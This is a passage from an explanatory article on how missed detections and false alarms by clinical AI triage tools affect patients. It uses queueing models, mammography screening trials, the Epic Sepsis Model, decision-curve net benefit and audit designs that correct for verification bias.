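| AI with few false alarms, and a cap | 38.5 minutes | 979 minutes | 114.4 minutes |
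| Perfect AI | 30.3 minutes | 320 minutes | 131.5 minutes |

With few false alarms, the mean wait for pneumothorax fell by more than half, but the longest rose from about 15 hours to nearly 20. Baltruschat and colleagues attribute the increase to X-rays that the AI wrongly took to be free of findings, which went to the end of the worklist. The perfect AI supports this explanation, because with no misses the longest wait fell to little more than 5 hours. (The paper's abstract pairs the mean of 35.6 minutes with the longest wait of 1,293, although these come from different settings.)

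Cutting the miss rate from 18% to 5% didn't shorten the longest wait. Among a million X-rays there were about 38,000 pneumothoraces, and the AI still missed roughly 1,900 of them, down from 6,900. A few of those misses were bound to fall at the worst possible times, and the extra false alarms put more X-rays ahead of them. The longest wait in a simulation also depends heavily on chance, so the difference between 1,178 and 1,293 minutes probably means little. The lower miss rate would still have spared thousands of patients a delay, and a count of the pneumothorax patients who waited more than, say, four hours would have shown this better.

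Most missed patients waited far less than 20 hours. The AI looked for eight findings, and only 31% of the X-rays in the hospital's sample were normal, so a patient with a missed pneumothorax could still move up the queue because of another finding, such as fluid around the lung. If patients whose pneumothorax the AI detected waited at least 30.3 minutes, as they would with a perfect AI, the published means imply that those whose pneumothorax it missed waited no more than about an hour on average, which is less than the 80 minutes they would have waited without AI.

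Missed patients were at risk when the AI flagged nothing else on their X-rays, because those X-rays then waited with the normal ones. The mean wait for normal X-rays rose from 80 minutes to 114. Missed patients waited longer than 114 minutes on average, because that mean includes normal X-rays that false alarms moved up the queue.

The cap on waiting time cut the longest wait for pneumothorax from 1,178 minutes to 979 and added only 3 minutes to the mean wait. For fluid around the lungs, the longest wait fell from 2,144 minutes to 1,357. These longest waits were still 10% longer than without AI for pneumothorax and 46% longer for fluid, though Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that the cap solves the problem of misses. A much shorter cap wouldn't close the gap. If most X-rays reached it, most would have top priority, and the radiologist would again read them in order of arrival.

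### Conditions that no tool looks for

A patient with an urgent condition that the software was not designed to find gets no more priority in the queue than one it missed. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended the FDA model to departments that use several tools at once. By then the FDA had cleared more than 87 triage products, most of them for a single condition.

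The extended model treats a condition without a tool as if it had one with 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity, which flags no patients. One of the paper's examples is subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. If a hospital has triage software for other kinds of stroke but not this one, patients with this bleed wait behind everyone the software flags. This can happen even when the conditions are found on different kinds of scan. Blocked arteries usually show up on scans taken with contrast dye and subarachnoid bleeds on scans without it, but one radiologist may read both from the same queue.

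Mastrianni and colleagues found that triage tools for brain scans greatly shortened the wait for the conditions they targeted but could substantially delay the diagnosis of other urgent ones. The formula for $W_-$ illustrates how this delay builds up as a hospital adds tools. With the same workload as in the earlier example, an unflagged patient would wait 38 minutes instead of 29 if the tools together flagged 40% of all images, even though each tool might look harmless when studied alone.

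A hospital can put all flagged images into one group or rank them by how urgent the suspected condition is. Compared with a single group, ranking shortens the wait for patients with the most urgent condition and lengthens it for those whose flagged condition ranks lower. If reading times are equal, ranking doesn't change the wait for patients whom every tool misses, because their images are read after all the flagged ones either way.

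Tests of these tools will rarely detect this kind of delay. A company that tests software for blocked arteries would count a patient with a subarachnoid bleed as a correct negative, and the patient's longer wait wouldn't affect the software's measured sensitivity or specificity.

### Waiting times in real departments

Measurements from hospitals show that triage software can greatly speed up the reading of flagged scans. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies. Software that reordered the worklist cut reporting times by 43.7%, while software that only sent a notification cut them by 7.6%. Reordering alone can't shorten the average wait over all patients, so the 43.7% presumably reflects the cases that the software moved forward. The difference also suggests that missed patients lose less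 time when the software only notifies the radiologist, because fewer scans move ahead of theirs.

The clearest results concern bleeding in the brain. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes a study in which the median time to a report fell from 512 minutes to 19 for scans that doctors had ordered as non-urgent but the AI flagged. The radiologists didn't know that the software had changed the reading order, so the improvement came from the reordering itself. In another study, where radiologists could see the flags, the mean time for flagged scans fell from 674 minutes to 70 for outpatients and from 390 to 352 for inpatients, with no significant change for emergency patients. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* reports the same pattern for the delay before a radiologist opened the scan.

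These times are only for scans that the software flagged, so they don't include missed bleeds. The queue model can give a rough estimate of the delay for those patients. Suppose a hospital's software flags 8% of head scans and its radiologists are busy 80% of the time. An unflagged patient would then wait about 7% longer from scan to report than without triage. For an outpatient whose report would have taken 11 hours, that is about 45 minutes. If the software had flagged the same patient's scan, the report might have arrived after an hour, so the miss could delay it by almost 11 hours.

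Emergency patients probably have less to gain or lose, because radiologists already read their scans quickly. But the model assumes that nobody intervenes. Without triage software, a worried doctor may phone the radiologist to ask for an early reading. If doctors come to assume that the software would have flagged anything serious, they may call less often, and missed patients would then lose much more than 7%. This is a conjecture, and times for flagged scans can't test it. Baltruschat and colleagues also warn that when waits are long, the doctors who ordered the X-rays may try to interpret them on their own and overlook subtle findings.

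How much a delay matters also depends on which bleeds the software misses. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* covers 4,946 emergency head scans with 267 known bleeds. The software missed 33 bleeds that the reporting radiologists caught, and flagged 29 that the radiologists missed. In a reordered queue, the radiologists would still have diagnosed the 33 patients, but later. The count leaves out any bleeds that both the software and the radiologists overlooked, because a specialist reviewed only the scans on which they disagreed.

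In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, software missed 11 bleeds in patients with head injuries. Ten were in the mildest class of the severity scale. The eleventh was in an 83-year-old who stayed under observation for four days and went home without an operation. Two of the 11 patients died in hospital, one of a stroke caused by a blocked vessel and the other of a complication of COVID-19. An extra half-hour's wait would probably have made no difference to these patients. Eleven cases are too few to rule out an occasional dangerous miss, but they suggest that the bleeds that most need quick treatment are also the easiest for software to find.

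The same software raised 46 false alarms, each of which would have slightly delayed the unflagged scans. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* reports that one or two of every ten flagged scans at a busy Australian trauma centre had no bleed. Those scans built up on the radiologists' display, putting the radiologists at risk of alert fatigue.

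*Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, published in July 2026, reports that results for 375 emergency brain scans were available after an average of 12 minutes from the AI and 71 minutes from a radiologist. The difference shows how much time a correct flag could save, but a patient whose bleed the AI misses doesn't benefit from getting a wrong result sooner.

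Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, timed eight radiologists in Singapore as they reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays in an order set by AI, with software that drafted the reports. The median time from the start of the session to the finished report fell from 563 minutes to 19 for X-rays the AI classed as critical, and from 672 to 64 for those it classed as normal.

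In this study, every patient's report was ready sooner, even for those at the back of the queue. Triage alone can't do that, but the radiologists also worked much faster, taking a median of about half a minute per report instead of two minutes, which more than made up for any delay from reordering. Some of the speed may have come from seeing the same X-rays a second time. The drafting software and the new order were also introduced together, so the study can't separate their effects.

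In Singapore, the AI assigned the urgency classes. If it had classed an X-ray with a pneumothorax as normal, the patient would have counted as normal in the results and waited as long as that group, typically 64 minutes instead of 19. On 33 of the X-rays, the radiologists added a finding that the AI had not flagged. The reporting times for those 33 would directly measure how long missed patients waited, although only a few of the findings may have been urgent.

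Delays can be much longer outside radiology. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, an evaluation across the health service in Wales from October 2026, tested software that analyzes stomach tissue samples. At one site, the median wait for a routine report was 26 working days. The software flagged all 40 cancers among 848 cases, including six that doctors had sent as routine. In a simulation, those six moved to the front of the queue on the first day. Because the software missed no cancers, the simulation couldn't show how a miss would affect a patient's wait. Six is also a small sample. Software that missed one in ten of these unsuspected cancers would still find all six about half the time.

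### One reader instead of two

In most European breast screening programmes, two people read every mammogram. A second reader can catch a cancer that the first overlooked, including one that the software also missed. Some programmes now want to use AI to decide which mammograms need two readers, because radiologists are scarce and nearly all the women screened are healthy.

Suppose one reader would find 60% of the cancers that the AI misses, and a second would find half of the rest. Together they would find 80%. If the AI's low score sends these mammograms to a single reader, the 20% that only the second reader would have found go undetected. This loss occurs even if the score doesn't influence the remaining reader. It would be larger if that reader also searched less or dismissed unmarked abnormalities, as in the mammography experiments described earlier.

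The randomized Swedish trial mentioned earlier, known as MASAI, tested such a system. Its AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. About 90% of mammograms therefore had a single reader, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

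The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which include cancers that both the AI and the reader missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The rates quoted earlier are based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, in groups of about 53,000 women each (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

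Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. They narrowly ruled this out, as the result is compatible with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of 18%. A rise of 18% would mean about 17 more interval cancers in a group of this size. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, so the differences are weak evidence of a real effect.

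The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

This is strong evidence that the whole system is at least about as safe as two readers without AI. It doesn't show that removing the second reader was harmless for the women whose cancers the AI scored low. The AI's marks may have helped radiologists find enough extra cancers to raise the total, even though a few of these women were worse off.

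*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the version of the software used in MASAI to past Norwegian mammograms. In that study, 87% of the cancers that two readers had found at screening received a score of 10, compared with 45% of interval cancers. These results suggest that under the Swedish rule, 13% of the cancers that two readers can find would go to a single reader.

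If the same held in Sweden, that would be about 0.65 cancers per 1,000 women. The single reader would still find many of these, so the loss would be well below 0.65. The net gain in the trial was 1.4 per 1,000, so the benefits probably outweigh the harm.

More than half of the interval cancers in the Norwegian data also had scores below 10. Two readers had already failed to find these cancers, so many may have been invisible or not yet present at screening. Using one reader instead of two would change little for these cases.

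### Less time on images tagged as normal

The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, but the AI software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal in their worklist. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software had classified it as highly suspicious, a feature called the safety net showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

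Radiologists using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms it tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those it left unclassified and 99 seconds on those that could trigger the safety net. The means were 39 seconds for mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds for all the others. Cancers that the AI tagged as normal therefore tended to get less of a radiologist's time than other cancers.

The tag may not have made radiologists hurry. Mammograms that look normal to software are often easy for people too, so radiologists might have read them just as quickly without the tag. Eisemann and colleagues could measure reading times only when radiologists used the software, so they had no times without it for comparison. The Singapore study did have a comparison, and the median time for X-rays that the AI classed as normal fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. But the drafting software had already written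 most of the report, so much of the time saved may have been spent typing rather than looking at the X-ray.

The safety net appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, and radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them. Of those 1,077 women, 204 had cancer, accounting for about 12% of all the cancers found in the group. The second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

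The safety net helps a woman only when the radiologist misses a cancer that the AI has marked as suspicious. If the AI misses the cancer, no message appears, and she depends on radiologists who have seen the word "normal" next to her name.

The software also assessed the control group's mammograms, but the radiologists did not see the results. The two groups can therefore be compared on how often radiologists found cancer in women whose mammograms the software classified as normal.

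| Mammograms the AI considered normal | Radiologists saw the tag | Radiologists did not see the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled for further tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

Radiologists who could see the tag found 20 cancers but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate, so the tag may have led them to overlook around 16. Radiologists in Germany hold a consensus meeting when at least one reader is suspicious, and they did so about equally often in both groups. So they don't seem to have cleared the tagged mammograms without scrutiny. They could still have been less likely to notice faint signs of cancer, or to order a biopsy after recalling the woman.

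The numbers in this comparison are so small that the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists also decided for each mammogram whether to use the software, and they used it more often for those it had tagged as normal. If they tended to switch to their usual viewer when something looked odd, more of the difficult cancers would have ended up in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for such choices in their main results, but not in these counts. Interval cancers among women whose mammograms were tagged as normal would be better evidence, since they would include the cancers that radiologists overlooked.

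Even if the tag did cause 16 misses, the 204 cancers found through the safety net would far outnumber them. A screening programme might use the same reasoning to stop having radiologists read mammograms tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that, if those mammograms had gone unread, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6% higher, and radiologists would have had less than half as many mammograms to read. But the 20 women whose cancers radiologists found despite the tag would have received a normal result.

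## How the cost of a miss compares with the cost of a false alarm

The possible harm and the benefit in the German study were both counts of cancers, so they were easy to compare. False alarms are harder to weigh against misses, because someone has to decide how many needless tests or treatments are acceptable to avoid missing one patient.

### What each error costs

A miss deprives the patient of the benefit of prompt treatment. The patient may die as a result, but the harm is often much smaller, because staff may notice the illness soon afterwards or the treatment may not help much. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in sepsis treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Suppose this is a relative increase, 10% of septic patients die, and a miss delays treatment by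 three hours. The patient's risk of death would rise from 10% to about 11.2%, or roughly one extra death for every 80 misses. A miss that nobody notices for a day would do far more harm.

A false alarm usually does less harm than a miss, but false alarms affect more people. The flagged patient may have needless blood tests, antibiotics or a biopsy, and may worry about a disease they don't have. Other patients wait longer while staff respond to the alert. *Rule-Based Electronic Sepsis Alerts Identify High-Risk Patients Despite Poor Diagnostic Accuracy* (Lowney, Hirth and colleagues) notes that alerts based on loose criteria have led doctors to diagnose sepsis wrongly and prescribe antibiotics inappropriately.

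Nearly all the harm from a miss falls on the patient, whereas staff share the burden of false alarms and notice it every day. A hospital that judges a tool by staff complaints will therefore tend to give false alarms too much weight.

### How many false alarms one miss is worth

Doctors already weigh a miss against a false alarm when they decide whether a patient's risk is high enough to act on. The *threshold probability* is the risk of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between acting and not acting. The idea comes from a model by Pauker and Kassirer, which *The threshold model revisited* describes in terms of four possible outcomes, based on whether the patient is ill and whether they are treated.

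Let $B$ be how much an ill patient gains from treatment, and $H$ how much treatment harms a patient without the disease. At the threshold probability $p_t$, the expected gain equals the expected harm:

$$p_t\,B = (1-p_t)\,H \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{B}{H} = \frac{1-p_t}{p_t}$$

A miss loses benefit $B$ and a false alarm causes harm $H$, so one miss is as bad as $(1-p_t)/p_t$ false alarms. That is 19 false alarms when the threshold $p_t$ is 5%, nine when it is 10%, and one when it is 50%.

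Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, show how the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile depends on the treatment. Suppose a drug causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worth taking at a heart attack risk of 10% or more, because 10% of 10% is 1%. If it prevents 20% of them, the threshold falls to 5%, because missing someone who would have a heart attack does more harm when the drug is more effective.

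The threshold also depends on the patient. A man with young children may want a prostate biopsy at a low risk of cancer, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may want to wait. Experts also disagree on the figure. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, suggested a range of 10% to 40% for prostate biopsy, whereas anything above 20% is unreasonable according to the 2019 guide, which is about aggressive cancers. A missed cancer is as bad as 1.5 needless biopsies at a threshold of 40%, and four at 20%.

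Vickers and Elkin used this exchange rate in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) to score tests and prediction models. If a tool gives $TP$ true positives and $FP$ false positives among $n$ patients, its total value is $TP \times B - FP \times H$. Dividing by $nB$ gives the *net benefit*, measured in true positives per patient:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

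In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the tool had 40 true positives and 95 false positives. At a threshold of 5%, the 95 false positives cancel out five true positives, so the net benefit is 0.035. The tool is as useful as one that finds 35 ill patients per 1,000 with no false positives. Misses don't appear in the formula, but each one lowers the net benefit because it means one fewer true positive.

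A tool is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of acting on every patient and that of acting on none. Acting on none always has a net benefit of zero. In the example, acting on everyone also has a net benefit of zero at a threshold of 5%, because the 950 false alarms cancel out the 50 true positives.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool made by the US health records company Epic Systems, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The model calculates a risk score for each hospital patient every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

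Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 6.6%. Set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). It caught sepsis in 843 stays and raised 6,128 false alarms. Epic had reported much better accuracy, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* considers imprecise.

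Suppose acting on an alert means reviewing the patient for sepsis. The table gives the net benefit of three policies, in true positives per 1,000 stays.

| Policy | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Review every patient | 17.2 | −37.4 |
| Review flagged patients | 13.5 | 4.2 |
| Review nobody | 0 | 0 |

At a 5% threshold, reviewing everyone is better than following the alert. It catches the 1,709 septic patients the model missed and adds 29,775 false alarms, about 17 for each extra septic patient, which is within the 19 that the threshold allows. A 10% threshold allows only nine, and following the alert is then the best of the three options.

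These results depend on the risk among flagged and unflagged patients. Following the alert is better than reviewing everyone if the unflagged patients' risk is below the threshold, and better than reviewing nobody if the flagged patients' risk is above it. In Michigan, 5.4% of unflagged patients and 12.1% of flagged patients had sepsis, so following the alert was the best policy only for thresholds between those two values.

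In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems, with the alert threshold at each site set to give 60% sensitivity. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it without local retraining at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. Dutta and colleagues tested a retrained version at Mass General Brigham. The risks for unflagged patients given below are calculated from the published rates.

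| Health system | Sensitivity | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, first version | 33% | 12% | 5.4% |
| Michigan | 60% | 13% | 2.0% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 60% | 26% | 3.0% |
| Emory | 60% | 25% | 1.5% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Tufts | 62% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Mass General Brigham | 82% | 11% | 0.7% |

With the second version, following the alert is the best of the three policies at every site, whether the threshold is 5% or 10%. Differences between the patients explain some of the change, because sepsis was rarer in most of the later studies, which included many people who visited the emergency department and went home. But part of the improvement comes from the tool itself, because Wong, Currey and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients. At 60% sensitivity, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version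 had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the second. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

The second version's sensitivity is lower if patients it couldn't score are included. It needs a blood count to give a reliable result in the first hour, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out septic patients who met the criteria before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all septic patients. If they are treated as misses, the sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%.

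The false alarms also look worse when alerts are counted instead of patients. At Tufts, the model flagged about six patients without sepsis for each one who developed it. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the model's predictions hour by hour, they found about 24 false alerts for each correct one. If staff had to review every alert separately, that would exceed the 19 false alerts per correct one that a 5% threshold allows.

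### What the calculation leaves out

Clinicians were already treating most of the septic patients whom the first version caught, but the calculation assumes that they act on every alert and do nothing for anyone else. Wong and colleagues report that only 183 of the septic patients the first version identified had not received timely antibiotics. The alert therefore raised about 33 false alarms for each patient whose treatment it could have sped up, and following it was worthwhile only at thresholds below about 3%. This slightly understates the alert's value, because staff would have reviewed some of the falsely flagged patients anyway.

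The calculation also leaves out clinicians' reliance on the alert. If the missing alerts had lowered clinicians' own sensitivity for the 1,709 missed patients by 11 percentage points, about 183 of those patients would have gone untreated for longer, cancelling out the alert's benefit for detection even if staff had responded perfectly to every correct alert. Nobody measured whether this happened in Michigan, but 11 points is well below the losses of 29 points among the students prescribing drugs and 32 points among the mammography readers in the 2026 study.

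At the Melbourne hospital that Lowney and colleagues studied, a rule-based alert caught only 1,331 of 5,058 septic admissions (26%), but it raised just 2,680 false alarms among more than 142,000 admissions. Following the alert had a higher net benefit than reviewing everyone or nobody at any threshold between about 3% and 33%. The hospital still switched it off, because of these results and the approaching COVID-19 pandemic. Lowney and colleagues argue that keeping an alert with such low sensitivity might have led to missed cases and delayed treatment. Net benefit can't be used to test this argument, because it assumes that staff would have done nothing for unflagged patients whether the alert was on or off.

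### How sensitive a tool has to be

A simple rule shows when a tool helps clinicians find more ill patients. Suppose that a correct flag raises a clinician's sensitivity by $G$ percentage points, and a tool miss lowers it by $L$. If the tool's own sensitivity is $Se$, the average change is

$$Se \times G - (1-Se)\times L$$

This is positive only if

$$Se > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

In the 2026 mammography study, $L$ was 32. Assuming $G$ is 5, the AI has to catch more than 86% of cancers before readers find more of them with it than without it. If $G$ is 10, the threshold is 76%. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports greater average accuracy with AI, but that average combines the cancers the AI caught with those it missed.

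The requirement is much lower in the prescribing experiment, where $G$ was about 41 and $L$ about 29, so the software had to catch only about 41% of errors to help. The losses in the two studies were similar, and most of the difference comes from $G$, although its value for mammography is a guess. Students who miss half the errors unaided gain much more from a correct warning than experienced readers who already find most cancers, so a tool good enough to help beginners could make experts worse.

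The 86% figure shouldn't serve as a standard for screening software. The 32-point loss behind it came from 14 cancers that the investigators included because the AI had missed them, and readers found 71% of these unaided. In ordinary screening, readers would probably find a smaller share of the cancers that the AI misses, and the loss $L$ can't exceed that share. If they would find only 20% unaided, $L$ is at most 20 and the required sensitivity is at most 80%. The order of the two reading sessions may also have inflated the 32-point loss.

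The rule covers only detection, and readers also made fewer false recalls with the AI. In the cases where the AI gave a false alarm, their specificity was 39% with it and 21% without it. On this test set, each reader using the AI made roughly two or three fewer false recalls but missed four or five more cancers, which few people would consider a good exchange. In ordinary screening, however, healthy women vastly outnumber women with cancer.

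Suppose an AI with 80% sensitivity reads the mammograms of 100,000 women, of whom 400 have cancer, and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy women. With $L$ at 32 and $G$ at 5, readers would miss about 26 more of the cancers that the AI misses and find 16 more of the others, so they would miss ten more cancers overall. If the share of the AI's false alarms that they dismissed also rose by 18 percentage points, they would make about 1,800 fewer false recalls. At a threshold of 2%, ten missed cancers are as bad as 490 false recalls, so the AI would do more good than harm.

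That conclusion depends on the 18-point gain, which is very unlikely to hold in practice. Unaided readers in the test recalled 79% of the healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, and a screening programme that recalled so many would soon be overwhelmed. If the gain were less than about 5 points, the AI in the example would do more harm than good.

### When false alarms are the bigger problem

Taib and colleagues conclude that companies should prioritize reducing misses, because readers can dismiss false alarms. AuntMinnie also quotes their warning that doing so shouldn't increase the number of prompts, which they associate with longer reading times. But the easiest way to reduce misses is to lower the score at which the AI places a prompt, which adds prompts. A company can avoid this trade-off only by making the AI more accurate.

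A miss is worse than a false alarm whenever the threshold probability is below 50%, as it is for most serious diseases. But false alarms can do more harm in total if there are enough of them. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a tool has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 100,000 patients, it finds 95 of the 100 who are ill and raises 4,995 false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, the false alarms are as bad as 263 misses, so the hospital would do better without the tool. At a threshold of 1%, they are as bad as only 50 misses, and the tool is worth using.

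Making this tool more sensitive could easily be a mistake. If its sensitivity rose to 99% and its specificity fell to 90%, it would find four more ill patients but raise another 4,995 false alarms, about 1,250 for each extra patient found. That is worthwhile only if the threshold, the lowest risk at which a clinician would act, is below 0.08%.

False alarms can also cause misses when staff are short of time. Suppose a nurse can review 20 patients in a shift. One tool flags 40 patients, four of whom have sepsis, and a stricter one flags 20, three of whom have sepsis. If the nurse chooses among the flagged patients at random, the reviews will find two cases on average with the more sensitive tool and three with the stricter one. Hospitals can face large numbers of alerts in practice. Wong, Currey and colleagues estimate that hospitals using the second version of the Epic model would have to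 handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurs within the next 12 hours.

Net benefit doesn't capture this shortage, because it gives every false alarm the same weight however many there are. The hundredth needless review in a day may take a nurse away from somebody who is seriously ill. At a threshold of 5%, reviewing every patient in Michigan had a higher net benefit than following the first version's alerts, but it would have required more than five times as many reviews, and a hospital without the staff to do them would not get that benefit.

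Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff, but this may cause the model to miss patients. Tuttle and colleagues calculated that if each alert silenced further ones for eight hours, the chance that the model scores a patient who is about to develop sepsis higher than one who isn't would fall from 62% to 53%. Guessing would give 50%. They suggest that an early false alarm often silences a later alert, when the patient is close to developing sepsis. The result comes from one health system and a version of the model that wasn't retrained locally, so silencing may do less damage elsewhere.

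### Who gets the blame for a miss

Clinicians may also consider their own legal risk, which can lead them to weigh the two errors differently than their patients do. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues studied this legal risk in a randomized experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

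AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a study in which participants randomly received one of five versions of the cases. One version didn't mention AI, while the others varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rates. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had detected the abnormality. Telling them how often the AI was wrong reduced this effect.

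Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants were less likely to blame the radiologist for missing an abnormality when the AI had also missed it than when the AI had found it. The shared miss still gave the radiologist little protection, according to notes for the podcast Code & Cure, a weaker source.

The study measured opinions about invented cases, so real juries may react differently. If they react the same way, radiologists will have a legal reason to act on flags they believe are false, because dismissing a correct flag looks worse than missing the same abnormality without AI. They will have no similar reason to take extra care over unflagged patients, though they could still take most of the blame for missing one who is ill, even if the lack of a flag contributed to the error.

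A 2026 follow-up by Bernstein and colleagues examined how the way radiologists work with AI affects liability. According to AJMC (2026), it is still unknown whether a "double-read" arrangement would reduce a radiologist's liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

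## How to measure both kinds of error

The comparisons in the previous section depend on knowing how many patients a tool misses, which hospitals rarely know. *Verification bias* arises when doctors test flagged patients for the condition more often than unflagged ones, so many misses go uncounted.

### Patients nobody tested

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 patients and flags 1,000 of them. The hospital tests every flagged patient and a random sample of 450 of the 9,000 unflagged patients.

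| | Tested | Ill among those tested | Estimated ill in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 of 1,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 450 of 9,000 | 1 | 20 |

Among the tested patients, the tool flagged 80 of the 81 who were ill, an apparent sensitivity of 99%. But each unflagged patient in the sample represents 20 (9,000 divided by 450), so the one ill patient the tool missed represents about 20. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 80 out of 100, or 80%. The unweighted specificity is too low, at 33% among the tested patients compared with about 91% after weighting. The false omission rate is 1 in 450, or 0.2%, and needs no weighting because it concerns only unflagged patients.

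This kind of correction can reverse a conclusion. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) invent an example of 500 people screened for cancer, in which doctors biopsy most of those with abnormal scans and a tenth of those with normal ones. Correction lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 91% to 57% and raises its estimated specificity from 58% to 91%.

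The weighting works only if the tested patients resemble the untested ones in the same group. Doctors who test an unflagged patient usually have a reason, such as a worrying symptom. If they had picked the 450 most worrying patients in the first example, the ill patient they found might have been the only one, and the true sensitivity could be 99%. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats the untested patients' diagnoses as missing data and notes that age, sex and symptoms may also affect who gets tested. Statisticians can adjust for such differences if the hospital recorded them, while a random audit of unflagged patients avoids the problem.

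### How large an audit has to be

An estimate based on one ill patient is very uncertain. The estimated sensitivity would have been 100% if the audit had found no ill patients, 67% if it had found two, and 57% if it had found three. Even if the tool really missed 20 of the 9,000, about 36% of random samples of 450 would include none of them and give an estimated sensitivity of 100%.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, give formulas for this design, in which reviewers check the records of all flagged patients and a random sample of the others. Applied to the example, their method gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 96%. When misses are rare, their formula for the standard error of the sensitivity simplifies to roughly

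$$SE \approx Se\,(1-Se)\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{c}}$$

where $f$ is the share of unflagged patients in the audit and $c$ is the number of misses it finds. The margin of error is about twice the standard error. The next table shows how it shrinks as the audit grows, if the tool's true sensitivity is 80%.

| Unflagged patients tested | Misses the audit would find on average | Margin of error for sensitivity |
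|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 31 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 20 points |
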